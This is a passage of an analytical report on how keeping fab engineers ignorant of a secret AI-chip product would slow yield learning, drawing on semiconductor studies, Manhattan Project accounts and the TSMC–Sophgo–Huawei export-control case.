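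The circuit description discloses much more. When a die gives the wrong answer to one of the tester's patterns of ones and zeros, diagnosis software looks for a broken gate or wire that would produce exactly those errors. Knowles, in *To improve yield, find the design-sensitive defects*, lists the software's inputs as a description of the design, the test patterns and the tester's record of failures. The description can be a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and their connections. Somebody could replace every meaningful name in it with a number and the diagnosis would still work, but the connections would show large arrays of multipliers. *ASSURE* (2020), which proposes a way to protect designs from foundries, warns that a rogue employee with the design files could work out what a chip does.

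Few people need access to the netlist, however. Chip designers often keep it and run the diagnosis themselves. A manager at Siemens, which sells diagnosis software, told Semiconductor Engineering that the results go to the customer, who passes them to the fab or test house. The fab might learn only that a certain layer keeps failing in one area of the die.

Without design data, engineers would take longer to find the causes of yield loss. Siemens' *Overcoming Systematic Yield Limiters with Diagnosis-Driven Yield Analysis* claims that combining layout and failure data cuts the time needed to find a cause by 75 to 90 percent, compared with using process data alone. If that is right, engineers without the design data would need four to ten times as long. The figure comes from a vendor and probably reflects favourable cases, but it is plausible that design data saves time on logic failures that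 leave no pattern on the wafer map.

Engineers less often need to know what the tests mean, but this is hard to hide from them. In Leachman's survey, some test programs rejected working chips because they relied on outdated assumptions about timing. Product engineers had to correct the programs, which required knowing how the chip should behave.

Researchers are working to combine these kinds of data. IEEE's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), a chapter of an industry roadmap, calls for software that correlates facility, design, process and electrical data with yield. Siemens (2025) describes an AI system that predicts defects from layouts. Researchers improved it by adding failure analysts' findings, because some real defect patterns were not apparent from the layout alone. Software like this could reduce the number of people who see the combined data, but the data would still have to be combined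 somewhere.

### How noise hides a real improvement

Even with all the right data, engineers often can't tell whether a change has worked. Wafers made with the same recipe have different yields, and this variation can hide the effect of an improvement.

Bohn measured the problem using the yields of individual wafers from four American plants owned by one company and a fifth run by a foreign subcontractor. Some plants supplied data from more than one period, making ten data sets in all. Within a batch, wafer yields typically varied by 9 to 39 percent of the average, depending on the plant and period. Factory managers said that most improvements after a product's first year were worth only 0.5 to 3 percent.

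Bohn then simulated split-lot experiments on a computer. The program drew two groups of 12 wafers at random from the same batch, sometimes picking the same wafer more than once, and compared their average yields. Since all the wafers had received the same treatment, any difference was noise. Repeating this many times showed how large the noise could be. Bohn could then add an imaginary improvement and count how often the better recipe would look worse.

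With a true improvement of 3 percent, engineers who chose the recipe with the higher average would have rejected the better one 18.5 percent of the time at the quietest plant and 40.5 percent at the noisiest, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Even a 10 percent improvement, which is rare, went unnoticed in up to 22.5 percent of the experiments, and in up to 34 percent with only three wafers per group. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent improvement, the plants would have needed between 41 and 630 batches. One plant in the middle of that range needed 148, more than seven weeks of output for a product with 20 batches a week.

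The data are more than 30 years old, and fabs now have far better inspection and process control, but the problem remains. Strojwas and colleagues describe a split-lot experiment on a 7 nm product in which the new recipe improved yield by more than 5 percent, yet the final yields of the two groups overlapped so much that the benefit was hard to see.

Large dies also add noise. A wafer with 80 dies and a yield of 50 percent has 40 good dies on average, but chance alone would make that number vary by about 4.5, or 11 percent. For a wafer with 640 phone processors and a yield of 90 percent, the variation would be 1.3 percent. So even in a perfectly stable fab, an experiment on the AI chip with 12 wafers per group would miss a 3 percent improvement about a quarter of the time.

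### What happens when teams split the data

The noise in a comparison shrinks only with the square root of the number of wafers. If σ is the typical variation between wafers, as a fraction of the average yield, and each group has n wafers, the typical error in the measured difference is

e = σ·√(2/n)

With σ at 0.2 and 12 wafers per group, e is about 0.08, far larger than an improvement of 0.03. Engineers would need about 146 wafers per group, or 12 batches, to choose the better recipe nine times out of ten. If four isolated teams split those wafers equally and were not allowed to compare results, each team would choose correctly only about 74 percent of the time.

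Kill ratios are also less certain when engineers have fewer dies to study. If 200 dies have a certain defect and 30 percent of them work, the kill ratio in the earlier example is probably between 0.5 and 0.7. With only 20 such dies, it could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.9, and the engineers could not tell whether the defect was a minor problem or their worst one.

The search for faulty machines is also harder. The 500 wafers in the earlier example make up 20 batches. If they pass through ten etching chambers, each chamber handles two batches, which is too few to identify a faulty chamber with any confidence. Records from 200 batches of ordinary products would add 20 batches per chamber. The fab could pool all these records under code names, since a faulty chamber usually harms more than one product. Hiding the names would barely hinder the engineers here, but if the secret product's records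 were kept separate, they would lose most of the evidence.

Engineers can avoid some of the noise by measuring the suspected cause directly instead of waiting for the final yield. In the 7 nm experiment, software sorted the product's wiring into families of similar patterns, and an electron-beam machine checked more than 20 billion examples. In the worst family, the new recipe cut failures from about 27 per wafer to about two. It also increased failures in other families near the wafer's edge, which the engineers could not have seen from the final yield. They saw this long before the wafers were finished, but only because they had the product's layout. Without it, they would have needed to run many more batches and count the good dies at the end.

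## What keeping teams apart costs in working chips

Isolated engineers take longer than open teams to find and remove the causes of chip failure, and the fab makes fewer working chips in the meantime. The loss depends on how much secrecy slows the engineers down, how large the die is and how mature the process is.

### A model of the penalty

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a new process starts with one chip-killing defect per square centimetre, and engineers can eventually bring this down to 0.1 but no lower. After t months the defect density is

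D(t) = 0.1 + 0.9·exp(−kt)

where k is the learning rate. A k of 0.15 means that engineers remove about 14 percent of the remaining avoidable defects each month. Let k be 0.15 in an open fab, where teams share freely, and 0.10 in a secretive fab, where they do not. After 12 months, D is about 0.25 in the open fab and 0.37 in the secretive one. The Poisson formula, Y = exp(−A·D), then gives these yields:

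| Die | Open fab | Secretive fab | Working dies lost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (phone processor) | 78.0% | 69.0% | 12% |
| 4 cm² (smaller AI die) | 37.0% | 22.7% | 39% |
| 6.65 cm² (larger AI die) | 19.1% | 8.5% | 56% |

The secrecy is the same in every row, but the fab loses about one in nine phone processors to it and more than half of the larger AI dies. The ratio of the secretive fab's yield to the open fab's is exp(−A·ΔD), where A is the die area and ΔD is the 0.12 difference in defect density, so the loss grows with die area. To make 10,000 AI chips with two of the larger dies each, the open fab would need about 1,300 wafers at this point and the secretive fab about 2,950.

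How many working chips the fab loses depends on how much secrecy lowers the learning rate, k. The next table shows the secretive fab's yields after 12 months for a range of learning rates.

| k | 1 cm² | 4 cm² | 6.65 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (no penalty) | 78.0% | 37.0% | 19.1% |
| 0.14 | 76.5% | 34.3% | 16.9% |
| 0.125 | 74.0% | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 69.0% | 22.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.075 | 62.8% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
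| 0.05 | 55.2% | 9.3% | 1.9% |

In the earlier example, engineers who pooled their wafers chose the better recipe 90 percent of the time, while isolated teams chose it 74 percent of the time. These figures give a rough check on the choice of 0.10. Suppose that half of all proposed changes help and the other half do equal harm. Net progress is then proportional to the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.80 for the pooled engineers and 0.48 for the isolated teams. Isolation would cut the learning rate by 40 percent, from 0.15 to 0.09. But the example assumed that the teams could compare nothing, which is stricter than most real secrecy would be.

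In the model, the secretive fab takes one and a half times as long as the open fab to reach any given defect density, so its yield after 18 months is what the open fab had after 12. The relative loss is greatest after about eight months and then shrinks as the process matures. After three years, the larger AI die yields 50 percent in the open fab and 44 percent in the secretive one, so the secretive fab needs about 570 wafers to make 10,000 working chips instead of about 500.

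A state that needed chips quickly could not wait for that. If both fabs started 500 wafers a month from the first day, after two years the open fab would have enough good dies for about 95,000 AI chips, while the secretive fab would have enough for about 52,500. If they made phone processors instead, the secretive fab would fall only about 9 percent behind.

The model could overstate or understate the loss. It ignores the fact that defects tend to cluster, and clustering reduces the loss. With a cluster parameter of 2, the larger AI die would yield 30 percent in the open fab after a year and 20 percent in the secretive one, a loss of a third instead of more than half. The model also assumes that isolated engineers eventually find every cause of defects that open teams would find. If they never found some of them, and their defect density settled at 0.15 instead of 0.1, the final yield would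 be 37 percent instead of 51 percent, and the loss would be permanent.

### What chip plants reveal about learning

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and was not an incidental result of volume. A state that kept its engineers ignorant therefore could not count on yields rising simply because the fab ran more wafers.

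*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports an earlier version of that analysis, using quarterly defect densities for new processes at fabs in a University of California, Berkeley, survey. The fabs made memory, logic and custom chips. They learned faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. Fabs that began with very high defect densities struggled to catch up with the leaders, especially on the most advanced processes. An early handicap from secrecy might therefore last longer than it does in the model, where the two fabs always converge.

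Keeping teams apart requires extra engineers, and a fab may have to take them from its existing processes. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process slowed learning on a fab's existing ones, because managers moved scarce engineers over to debug it. A secret product inside a declared fab could lower the yield of the lawful products in the same way.

Appleyard and colleagues also estimated what poor yields cost, using eight processes for making the same generation of memory chip. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000 to process, or an average of about $15 per die before yield losses. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more for each good die than the producer with the best yields. Another process started so badly that the extra cost briefly exceeded $1,400 a chip. These commercial plants had every reason to share information internally, so large early losses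 are normal in the industry. A government could probably afford this, but it would have more trouble with the shortage of wafers, since it could not easily add machines to a fab without someone noticing.

The survey also provides a rough check on the model's numbers. One large chipmaker aimed for 0.2 defects per square centimetre when it released a process to volume production. In the model, the open fab reaches that level after about 15 months and the secretive fab after about 22.

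### Knowledge that does not travel

Hatch and Mowery's other main finding is that when a company develops a process in one plant and then moves it to another, it effectively loses some of what its engineers have learned, because that knowledge is specific to the first plant. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development plant, put it near the manufacturing plant and installed the same machines in both.

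Written instructions can't fully replace the people who wrote them. According to Appleyard and colleagues, the documents often cover a single process step and leave out the failed experiments that led to the final recipe. Details of those experiments may exist only in an engineer's notebook or memory, so the engineer has to be there for the transfer. If a state split its secret work between sites and gave each site only finished instructions, it would lose this knowledge, and engineers at one site might repeat experiments that had already failed at another.

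Appleyard and colleagues compared how two companies, which they call Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics, introduced a new process. Supreme's project ran about a year late. Its engineers held daily, weekly and quarterly meetings, yet communication between departments was often poor. Well into the second year, marketing and engineering had still not settled the size of the memory cell, the basic unit of the chip. A distant packaging plant gave low priority to the engineers' very small batches of test chips, which delayed the reliability tests. In a secret project, workers who did not know why a small batch mattered would probably give it low priority too.

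Communication accounts for only part of the year. About 90 percent of the steps in Supreme's process were new, compared with 50 to 55 percent in a typical new process. The development plant had only one of several critical machines. Managers also changed the destination plant less than six months before the transfer began, and the new plant used wafers of a different diameter.

Multiplex used a team of 20 to 30 people from both plants to move its processes. Each major group of machines had its own subteam, with at least one equipment engineer and one process engineer. Production staff spent six months to a year at the development site before taking the process back to their own plant. The two plants each ran part of the process on more than 200 test wafers to check that the results matched. Multiplex expected the second plant's yield to come within 1 percent of the first's.

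Not all of Multiplex's methods were open, however. Once a plant had received a process, its engineers could not change the recipe without strong data and a committee's approval. Appleyard and colleagues worried that such rules would discourage creativity, but Multiplex accepted the rules because they kept its plants identical. A plant that copies a finished process has less to discover than the plant that developed it, so limiting what its staff know about the product would probably reduce yield less. Someone would still have to do the learning first, and at Multiplex a mixed team did it.

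*The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences*, by Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, similarly attributes the very different fortunes of four of the industry's pioneering companies partly to how well each combined research with manufacturing.

### Which conversations matter

The problems engineers solve together often have little to do with the product. *Japanese and U.S. Semiconductor Firms* (Campbell, 2007) describes several in teaching cases about individual fabs. At a Japanese fab, an engineer noticed a sudden rise in defects after one etching step and contacted headquarters, as company procedure required. About half the problems this engineer reported had already been solved at another of the company's fabs or were easy for the experts at headquarters. This one was new, and the engineer and a colleague from development collected more data at every stage of the process and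 traced the defects to a leaking gas line.

At an American fab, a system that delivered liquid chemicals kept drifting out of specification. An engineer suspected a pump and tested the system step by step, but didn't find the fault. The engineer then brought together the machine's supplier, the chemicals supplier and the fab's own process and equipment engineers, and within two weeks they found faulty hardware. At another American fab, a polishing machine occasionally and unpredictably broke wafers. The responsible engineer couldn't reproduce the fault with blank wafers, so operators began recording the machine's settings after each breakage. A team of engineers, operators and technicians eventually found that the instructions for loading wafers were too vague.

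These teams needed access to one another and to records from other plants, but they didn't need to know what the chips were for. Campbell says that most companies had no formal channel for passing solutions between plants, so their engineers solved the same problem several times. A state could hide the product behind a code name and still let engineers talk about gas lines and pumps.

Secrecy could do more damage by keeping out suppliers. Weber (2002), in *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, found that chipmakers and their suppliers each hold knowledge the other needs to solve a problem, but often can't pass it on quickly enough to avoid heavy losses. They cope by sending experts to work at each other's sites, which has created a shortage of experts. The evidence is 69 solved problems that 37 industry experts recounted in interviews, described in an earlier paper of the same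 title (Weber and Von Hippel, 2001). A declared fab could still receive its suppliers' engineers, at least for machines it used for lawful products. An undeclared fab would have to trust them to keep its existence secret or manage without them.

*Employment Practices and Semiconductor Manufacturing Performance* (Appleyard and Brown, 2001) compared companies in the United States, Asia and Europe on training, collaboration and how much employees took part in solving problems. The more successful chipmakers involved every occupation in problem-solving, with engineers in the lead. But operators and technicians contributed less than studies had found in car and steel plants. This suggests that a fab would lose little by keeping technicians ignorant of the product, as long as they could still report what their machines were doing.

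Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw studied 34 steel-mill production lines at 19 companies, using 2,355 monthly observations, according to the trade publication Venture Outsource. Shaw told the publication that problem-solving teams brought significant gains on complex work, such as improving quality, but not on simple tasks, such as organising shifts. *Strategic Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity*, in IndustryWeek, reports that such teams became almost universal on the lines with the most complex work during the five years of the study. Raising the yield of a new AI chip is also complex work, although rolling steel is a distant comparison.

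These studies compare companies that organise their engineers differently, and none measures the effect of secrecy. A company with poor communication may also have other weaknesses. A direct test would compare similar products in similar fabs, where engineers in one fab knew what the product was and those in the other did not. No published study appears to have done this.

The studies suggest that the penalty depends more on which conversations a fab forbids than on how many people know the secret. Suppose that two-thirds of yield learning concerns machines and materials, which engineers can discuss freely under code names, and one-third concerns the layout, where secrecy halves the rate of progress. The learning rate, k, would then fall from 0.15 to 0.125. After a year, the fab would have lost 29 percent of its larger AI dies to secrecy, compared with 56 percent when k was 0.10. The split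 between the two kinds of learning is a guess, and layout problems might well account for more of the work on a new design.

### Two stories from the Manhattan Project

The best-known evidence that ignorance harms technical work comes from the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled two episodes from the war, when he was a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

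The first took place at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked. The people under them did not know what they were doing. Scientists at Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff at Oak Ridge never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected, because it wanted to keep everything known at Los Alamos in one place, but eventually let him go.

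Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode. Nobody there had considered that. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. In solution, perhaps a hundredth as much material could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby.

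Two groups at Los Alamos then calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, one for solutions and the other, under Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the danger worse than Segrè had thought. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed others stacked on the other side of the wall. The fairly simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes further apart.

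The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules unless they understood how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. After Feynman explained how neutrons behave, the engineers at Oak Ridge formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

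In the second story, a group at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to calculate the energy of the explosion. The Army had recruited clever high-school graduates with a talent for engineering and told them nothing about the project. They punched numbers they did not understand into cards, and finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over, he asked to tell them what the work was for, and the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, got permission from the security staff.

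By Feynman's account, a single lecture transformed the group by telling them that they were helping to fight a war and that a higher pressure in their results meant a more powerful explosion. They then worked at night without supervision, improved the method and invented several of the programs that the laboratory used. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their previous rate.

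This kind of understanding helped the group make a later improvement, which they could hardly have thought of if they had only known which buttons to press. When the machines made an error, the group used to go back and repeat the calculation. Then they noticed that an error on one card affected only neighbouring cards at first and spread a little further with each cycle. So they reran a small deck of about ten cards from around the error. It went through the machines faster than the full deck of about 50, and once it had caught up, they put the corrected cards back.

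### How much the stories prove

Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, from a talk full of jokes in which he often comes out as the hero. The ninefold speed-up also has other possible causes. The previous head of the group, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising and spent his time making a machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. The group got a new manager at about the time it was told what the work was. It also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. Feynman's account includes these changes, although he says that all he had to do was tell the group what the work was.

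Even if the explanation caused most of the improvement, the group learned both what the numbers meant and that the work mattered to the war. A fab could give its engineers much of both without telling them the truth. If they believed they were making a lawful processor for a national research computer, they would know which circuits mattered and could be proud of the work. Feynman's story is therefore much stronger evidence against telling people nothing than against telling them something false that still lets them understand the technical problem.

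The Oak Ridge story is relevant to yield because the trouble began with a faulty measurement. Written instructions had failed, and the solution required someone who knew what the result should look like to watch the work. The comparison has limits, since a fab has no equivalent of the chain reaction that could start if uranium was stored too close together. But the workers' ignorance was not the only cause of the hazard at Oak Ridge, since the Army officers who restricted the information had also missed it. The physicists who understood neutrons were at Los Alamos and did not know how the plant handled its uranium, and the plant's staff did not know about neutrons.

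Other people at Los Alamos did routine technical work well with much less explanation. *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) describes a group, mostly women, who did calculations on desk machines. Each followed instructions for working with numbers of 10 to 14 digits and checked her own results twice before a supervisor checked them. Some had degrees in mathematics or physics, and many were married to scientists, so they may have known about the project. Geoffrey Chew, who did calculations for the mathematician John von Neumann, is a clearer example. He did not understand the purpose of von Neumann's equations, but he could still work the keys and turn the results into curves.

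Feynman himself gives an example of the same thing. While the laboratory waited for its IBM machines, it tested the calculation with a room of women using desk calculators. One only cubed numbers, another only added, and each passed her card to the next. They worked much faster than people who did every step themselves, and until they got tired, they matched the speed the laboratory expected from the IBM machines.

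Dividing the work into small steps made it faster when somebody else had already designed the method. The IBM group needed to understand more once it had to find and correct errors and invent shortcuts. Most technicians in a fab follow methods that others designed, while yield engineers do the kind of troubleshooting and inventing that the IBM group did.

### China's lithography project

China's secret EUV project is a current example of technical work by isolated teams. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes involving thousands of engineers. Staff on Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep at work during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks have restricted access to their phones.

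At the time of the report, the prototype, which the team completed in early 2025, could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' sources blamed the delay largely on the difficulty of obtaining optics as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and none of them attributed any of it to keeping teams apart. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips, so the Chinese schedule is not obviously slow.

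The project shows how a secretive organisation can divide technical work. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of lithography machines and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for every successful reassembly. Someone can do that without knowing the state of the whole project. But the sources also said that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers, who already knew the technology intimately. The project had people with a broad view despite its secrecy because it had hired them from a company where they had gained that view openly. ASML told Reuters that it allows only selected employees to see its knowledge of the technology, so a company can evidently restrict information internally and still be the only one in the world to have mastered the technology.

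### A small group that sees everything

A state could tell only a small group about the secret chip, give that group all the data, including the layout, test results and wafer histories, and let it direct everyone else. The Manhattan Project worked roughly like this. Many workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, but the bomb still worked because the physicists at Los Alamos could bring together the parts of the work that mattered.

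The group would probably be smaller than the number of engineers who would normally recognise the chip, which an earlier estimate put at about 390 in a fab of 2,000 people. Ordinary engineers could handle faults in the machines and materials under code names, so the group would mainly need to study failures that depend on the layout and decide which ones mattered. If it could do this quickly enough to bring the learning rate back to 0.14, the fab would lose only about 12 percent of its larger AI dies after a year. But the group could easily become a bottleneck. Hatch and Mowery's results suggest that the number of engineers working on a problem affects how fast yields improve, and 30 people with complete data might still have too many failures to investigate.

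AI could relieve that bottleneck, because software can search far more maps, logs and measurements for patterns than a person can. TSMC already uses machine learning in yield analysis. It also advertises advanced process control, in which software adjusts machine settings in response to measurements, according to Baudin's *Quality and Me (Part I)*. The advertising does not show how much of the work still depends on engineers. SemiFA's diagnosis of the scratched wafer is a more concrete example. A technician could have replaced the gasket, as the system recommended, without knowing anything about the chip or how the system reached its diagnosis.

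This arrangement could work for many routine improvements. An engineer can etch a layer for two seconds longer without being told why, and operators already follow fixed procedures. Software could also select wafers for an experiment, compare the results and issue a new recipe, so most staff would see only the instructions for their own machine. The small group would check the software's analysis and deal with any results it left unexplained.

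People who notice things that nobody has recorded are harder to replace. At the American fab with the broken wafers, the engineer had too little data until the operators began to write down what they saw. The cause was how people loaded the machine. Segrè and Feynman found the hazards at Oak Ridge by walking through the plant. A modern fab records much more than either place did, and robots handle most of its wafers, so fewer causes would go unrecorded. But engineers still try new materials, modify machines and remember failed experiments that never reached a database, and AI can't use unrecorded information.

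There is no public example of a fab that has brought a new AI chip to a good yield by relying on software and a small informed group while the other engineers knew nothing about the product. The approach is most plausible on a mature process, where the remaining problems are familiar and slower learning does little harm. On a new process, the informed engineers would often have to go and ask the people running the machines what had changed. Those people could learn something about the product from the questions, especially if the same part of the die kept coming up.

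## What contract chipmakers already keep from their own staff

Foundries are the best evidence that a fab can make chips well while many of its engineers know little about them. Some of TSMC's customers, such as Nvidia and AMD, compete directly with each other. No customer would hand over a design if it expected a rival to see it, so a foundry has to limit access to each design while still delivering good yields. But the secrets it protects are mostly design details and customers' plans. Foundries have little reason to hide from their product engineers that a chip is an AI processor.

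### Who holds which part of a design

A foundry starts by giving the design company a kit of rules and models that describe what its process can print and how the transistors will behave. The designers write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns it into a netlist and then a layout. The foundry normally receives only the layout. The usual division looks roughly like this, although large customers negotiate their own terms:

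| Knowledge | Design company | Foundry | Test and packaging companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process recipes and defect data | Summaries | All | Little |
| Netlist | All | Usually none | Usually none |
| Layout | All | All | Outline and contact positions |
| Test program | Writes it | Runs some tests or sees results | Run most of it |
| Quantity | Its own orders | Wafers | Chips they handle |
| End use | Usually knows | What the customer states | What the customer states |

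The foundry could learn more from the layout than it usually does. Software can trace the wires and rebuild the netlist, and designers routinely do this to check that a layout matches the intended circuit. A contract often prevents the foundry from doing so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an American export rule, contracts may forbid foundries from analysing confidential material such as a design file, even though this would give a clearer idea of the chip's use and performance. The Bureau also says that performance is hard to judge from a design file.

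Foundry staff stay ignorant partly because they are told not to look. A state could tell its own engineers the same thing, and most would probably obey. But a mask-data engineer who became suspicious would still have the complete layout on the screen.

Ready-made circuit blocks can also reveal the product. Many designers buy the circuit that communicates with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a specialist company, and such blocks often carry digital tags in the layout so that the foundry can report their use for royalties. Someone who processed the tags could learn that the chip uses HBM without examining any transistors. A state could strip out the tags or design its own block, but either would mean more work for designers who know exactly what they are making.

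Foundry staff see less when another company does the packaging. The Bureau gives the example of a customer who orders a die with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the legal performance limit. The foundry's engineers could be wrong about the final product even if they could describe the die accurately.

### Code names, access rights and customer teams

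Inside the foundry, staff can use a product number instead of the customer's name. Machines use the number to select the right recipe, and planners use it to track wafers. Engineers can also use it to trace faults in machines and materials, so commercial secrecy hinders that part of yield learning very little.

Companies protect the more revealing files with access rights. They can let an engineer open one customer's layouts but not another's, record every file the engineer opens, and block copying. Fabs also commonly ban personal phones with cameras. In August 2025 TSMC announced that routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity and a possible leak of trade secrets, and Taiwanese prosecutors later charged three engineers over information about its 2 nm process. The monitoring detected the activity only after the engineers had obtained the information. That information concerned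 the process, which many engineers need to know about, rather than one customer's design.

Foundries that also design chips have to keep customers' data from their own designers. Samsung, whose processors compete with those of some potential customers, made its foundry a separate business unit in 2017. Intel announced in September 2024 that it would turn its foundry into a subsidiary, partly to separate outside customers more clearly from the rest of the company.

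Engineers assigned to a particular customer need much more information. Someone working on that customer's AI chip may know its layout, weak points and target speed, but nothing about the chip a nearby team is working on for one of the customer's competitors.

These barriers separate one customer's work from another's, so the people solving a product's problems can still talk to each other. A state that wanted to keep its engineers from recognising an AI chip would have to put barriers inside the product team, where they would reduce yield the most. The commercial arrangement is closer to the small informed group considered earlier, with the rest of the fab working from product numbers. It shows that a fab can routinely run this way, as long as the informed group includes the engineers who study the product's failures.

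The design company also has staff who know what the chip is for, and there can be many of them. Its engineers choose the arithmetic units, connect the memory and write the software that tests whether the chip runs AI models fast enough. Moving that work outside the fab reduces what fab staff know, but a state would still have to trust the designers to keep the secret.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

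In the best-documented case of a foundry misled about its customer, the hidden buyer was Huawei, which was obtaining AI processors. The United States imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and tightened them in 2020. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor containing several dies, and found one that TSMC had made. According to the Taipei Times (2024), TSMC notified the American government after learning of this. Two people familiar with the matter said the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered matching chips.

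Sophgo was an unlikely but plausible source of a leading AI processor. Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, describes it as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain, which is best known for Bitcoin-mining chips. The two companies share a co-founder, Micree Zhan. Two months before the discovery, a Taiwanese research institute had reported that Bitmain wanted to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips. A TSMC engineer who recognised Sophgo's order as an AI chip could have thought it was part of that plan.

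A Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) said that TSMC stopped shipments to a customer after discovering on 11 October that chips made for it had reached Huawei. Taiwan's economic ministry did not know the customer's name, but called it "an old client" that had worked with TSMC since before the 2020 controls took effect.

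Sophgo said that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that it complied with all applicable laws. It gave TSMC a detailed report to support its denial. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the United States changed its rules in 2020. Neither denial explains how a die matching Sophgo's order got into a Huawei processor, and no public account traces the dies' route from TSMC to Huawei.

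### How many dies, and what yield

Estimates of the quantity grew quickly. Data Center Dynamics' *China-based Sophgo implicated in TSMC-Huawei chip row* reported shipments of "hundreds of thousands of chips". *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials had told the center by March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated nearly three million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated more than 2.9 million.

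A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take more than 36,000 wafers even if every die worked. That is a large order, but TSMC ships more than ten million wafers a year, so most people in its fabs would have had no reason to notice it.

Huawei's reported spending gives a rough estimate of the yield. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's purchases of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo at about $500 million. If each wafer cost $10,000, a commonly quoted price for that node, Huawei bought 50,000 wafers. The 2.9 million dies then work out to 58 good dies per wafer, a yield of about 72 percent. For a die of 665 square millimetres, the Poisson formula implies a defect density of only 0.05 per square centimetre.

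The wafer price is an assumption, and the count may include dies that work with a few faulty blocks switched off. But unless the estimates are badly wrong, TSMC's mistake about the buyer did not lower its yields much, because an engineer looking for the cause of a short circuit does not need to know whose computer the chip will end up in.

Sources disagree about which die TSMC made. CSIS says it was the logic die for the Ascend 910B, and two of these dies go into the newer 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues that it was the die from the original Ascend 910 of 2019, and that TSMC had nothing to do with the 910B or 910C. Later evidence contradicts at least the claim about the 910C. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made their dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components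 in Top AI Chips* (2025).

### Did TSMC recognise the design earlier?

According to one account, TSMC had already turned away another company that brought it a design like the 910B. If so, someone at the foundry had recognised the chip despite a false customer name.

The evidence for a refusal is thin. A reader's comment below Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* attributes the claim to the Financial Times, but Shilov's article does not mention a refusal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls*, also citing the Financial Times, reported that TSMC had uncovered the scheme and "denied its services". But TrendForce, summarising the same newspaper report, wrote only that TSMC had received an order for a chip similar to the 910B, informed the Commerce Department and talked to the customer.

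Most likely, early reports described the Sophgo affair in different ways and a reader took them for two events. TSMC can't have refused all such orders, since the dies reached Huawei. It may have noticed the resemblance itself at some point, but the accounts that give a sequence put TechInsights' discovery before TSMC's warning to the government.

TSMC had a fair chance of recognising the design, since it had made an earlier version for Huawei before the sanctions. Someone who had worked on that version might have noticed the similarity, and software could have compared the two layouts. But that comparison would have meant using one customer's confidential design to check another's, which a foundry's secrecy rules discourage. The staff could also have changed since then. It is not publicly known whether anyone at TSMC made the comparison.

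### The American investigation

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo and in January 2025 put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, 2025). Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion if the wafers cost $500 million, as SemiAnalysis estimates. A fine that large would be rare. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 to settle a case over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei.

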